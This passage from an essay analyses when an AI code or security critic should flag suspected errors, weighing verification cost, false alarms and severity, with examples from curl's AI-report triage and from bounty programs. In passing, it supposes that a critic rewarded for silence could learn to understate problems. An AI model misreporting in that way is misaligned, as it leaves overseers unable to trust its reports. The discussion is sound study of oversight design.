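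A deposit can create the same incentives. The overseer charges $30 for every flag and pays S + F, or $220 for a $200 error, when the flag is right. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed a simple version in which a bug report costs $10 and an accepted one earns $20. That would discourage anyone who thought their report less than 50 percent likely to be accepted, but it would require the same confidence for a fatal flaw as for a trivial one.

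People can escape a penalty more easily than an AI critic in training can. Curl tried banning reporters who sent in AI-written junk, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. A deposit avoids this problem, but it also turns away honest people who lack the money or don't trust the overseer to judge them fairly. Their distrust may be justified, because an overseer who pays more for serious flaws saves money by calling a serious flaw minor. Even without a bounty, curl's maintainers have a reason to grade reports strictly, because every confirmed flaw means more work for them.

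The University of Bern's *ERROR* program pays investigators to look for mistakes in published papers, with larger payments for more severe ones. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* gives the rates as at least $285 for finding nothing, more than $1,000 for significant errors, and an extra $2,835 if the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. Because investigators are paid even if they find no errors, they will examine papers that are probably sound, and they have less temptation to exaggerate. This works because the program chooses whom to pay, whereas an open bounty that paid for finding nothing would attract people who hadn't checked the papers.

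None of these programs pays directly for avoided harm. Once someone has fixed a flaw, nobody can observe the damage it would have done, so the programs must use a severity grade as a proxy. An AI critic might also respond less than the formula predicts, as Arbiter did when Deng and colleagues penalized it for accepting faulty programs.

### Has anyone measured S, V or F?

The best information is about V, and most of it is practitioners' estimates. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took curl anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of its seven security maintainers. His October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), also give hours to days per issue and add that better reports take longer. This makes sense, because a reviewer can dismiss an obvious fake in minutes but has to work through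 a plausible claim.

Comments on ordinary code are usually quicker to check, but not always. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz), one of the reviewer's developers says she thought a comment was wrong and took an hour to discover that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. If a typical check took an hour, the last column of the first table would apply, and the reviewer should not comment on anything worth less than $100.

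Stenberg's slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. However, the 30 minutes is an assumption, and the company has an interest in making untargeted scanning look expensive.

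Nobody seems to have measured S directly. Bounty prices show what a company will pay for a flaw, which may be far less than the flaw would cost its users. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which is the right measure, but they give no figure. In science, an estimate may come from the University of Zurich's *ERЯOR* program, which lists the ratio of benefits to costs of paying for error detection as one of its two main goals.

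F is the least known of the three, and it can be large. One of Anthropic's reports to curl had the issue backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Usually the harm is that developers give later flags less attention. OpenAI and Cloudflare both say that developers ignore noisy reviewers, and they designed their systems around that belief. Neither reports an experiment that varied the number of false alarms and measured how many correct flags people then missed.

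### Should the threshold be high or low?

A high threshold protects the overseer's attention. Suppose a false alarm leads a developer to skip the next two flags, and a flag is worth $50 to her on average. F is then $100, not $20, and the threshold for a $200 error rises from 14 to 37 percent. If she gets too many flags, she may stop reading them altogether, as Knuth and Google did, at least for a time, and miss the good reports too.

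The formula can fail to account for this because F is a constant in it. If an error would cost $10,000, then under the formula even a 2 percent chance of one is worth reporting. On average, the overseer would check fifty such flags to find one real error, which would cost her $1,480 and save $10,000. But if she gives up after twenty false alarms, she will probably have paid for those checks without finding a real error.

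The same example is the main argument for a low threshold. Rare, severe errors often start as weak suspicions, and a critic told to report only what it is sure of will leave them out. Stenberg refuses to dismiss AI-written reports for this reason. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he argues that most of them are accurate, if wordy, and that leaving real vulnerabilities unfixed because AI found them would make users less safe, since attackers can run the same tools.

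A critic's mistakes about severity may also call for a lower threshold. S in the formula should be the average of the error's possible values, weighted by their probabilities, not the most likely value. Suppose a flaw appears to be worth $15 but has a 2 percent chance of being worth $10,000. Its average value is about $215, so the threshold falls from 86 percent to 13 percent. A critic that rounds the flaw down to "minor" and applies the threshold for minor flaws can discard it when it is worth reporting.

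When security reports misjudge a problem, they usually overstate it. Stenberg writes that a researcher understating a problem is "basically unheard of", and curl downgraded or rejected most of Anthropic's 45 findings. But people who submit reports for a bounty have reasons to exaggerate, while a critic that is rewarded more for staying quiet might learn to understate problems. An overseer would need to know which of these errors her own critic makes before correcting for it.

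Severity can also determine who reads a flag and how soon. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low and medium reports in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90 percent of submissions in recent years had been below high, and that the maintainers could quickly recognize them as such. Each report still takes as much work, but more people can share it. However, attackers learn of minor flaws earlier. The team considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but the rules of the public vulnerability catalogue would have let someone else list any real ones anyway.

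Cheap AI triage makes a lower threshold more attractive. Suppose a second model checks each flag for $1 and passes on 90 percent of correct flags and 20 percent of false ones. The table gives the probability at which a suspicion is worth reporting, again with V at $10 and F at $20.

| Error is worth | Straight to the overseer | Through the second model |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 86% | 67% |
| $200 | 14% | 4% |
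| $10,000 | 0.3% | 0.08% |

For a $200 error, a flag with more than a 53 percent chance of being right should skip the second model, because that model would discard a tenth of the correct flags and save very little. Cloudflare's coordinator does a similar job to the second model, and Anthropic follows the same logic when it advises asking for every finding and filtering the list afterwards.

These thresholds depend on the second model making different mistakes from the critic. If both are copies of the same model, the second may approve the critic's false alarms and reject suspicions that both rate as unlikely. A filter can also fail without anyone noticing, as Kodus found when its reviewer delivered an empty review. The overseer can check for both problems by reading a random sample of the flags the filter rejects.

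OpenAI and Cloudflare chose to show people only a few confident comments. This seems reasonable for everyday code review, where most errors do little harm and developers can stop using the tool, but it is a poor model for errors that could do great harm. When a critic reports fewer of its suspicions, the absence of comments is also weaker evidence that the code is safe. Developers may still take it as a sign of safety, and Trębacz reports that some have begun to.
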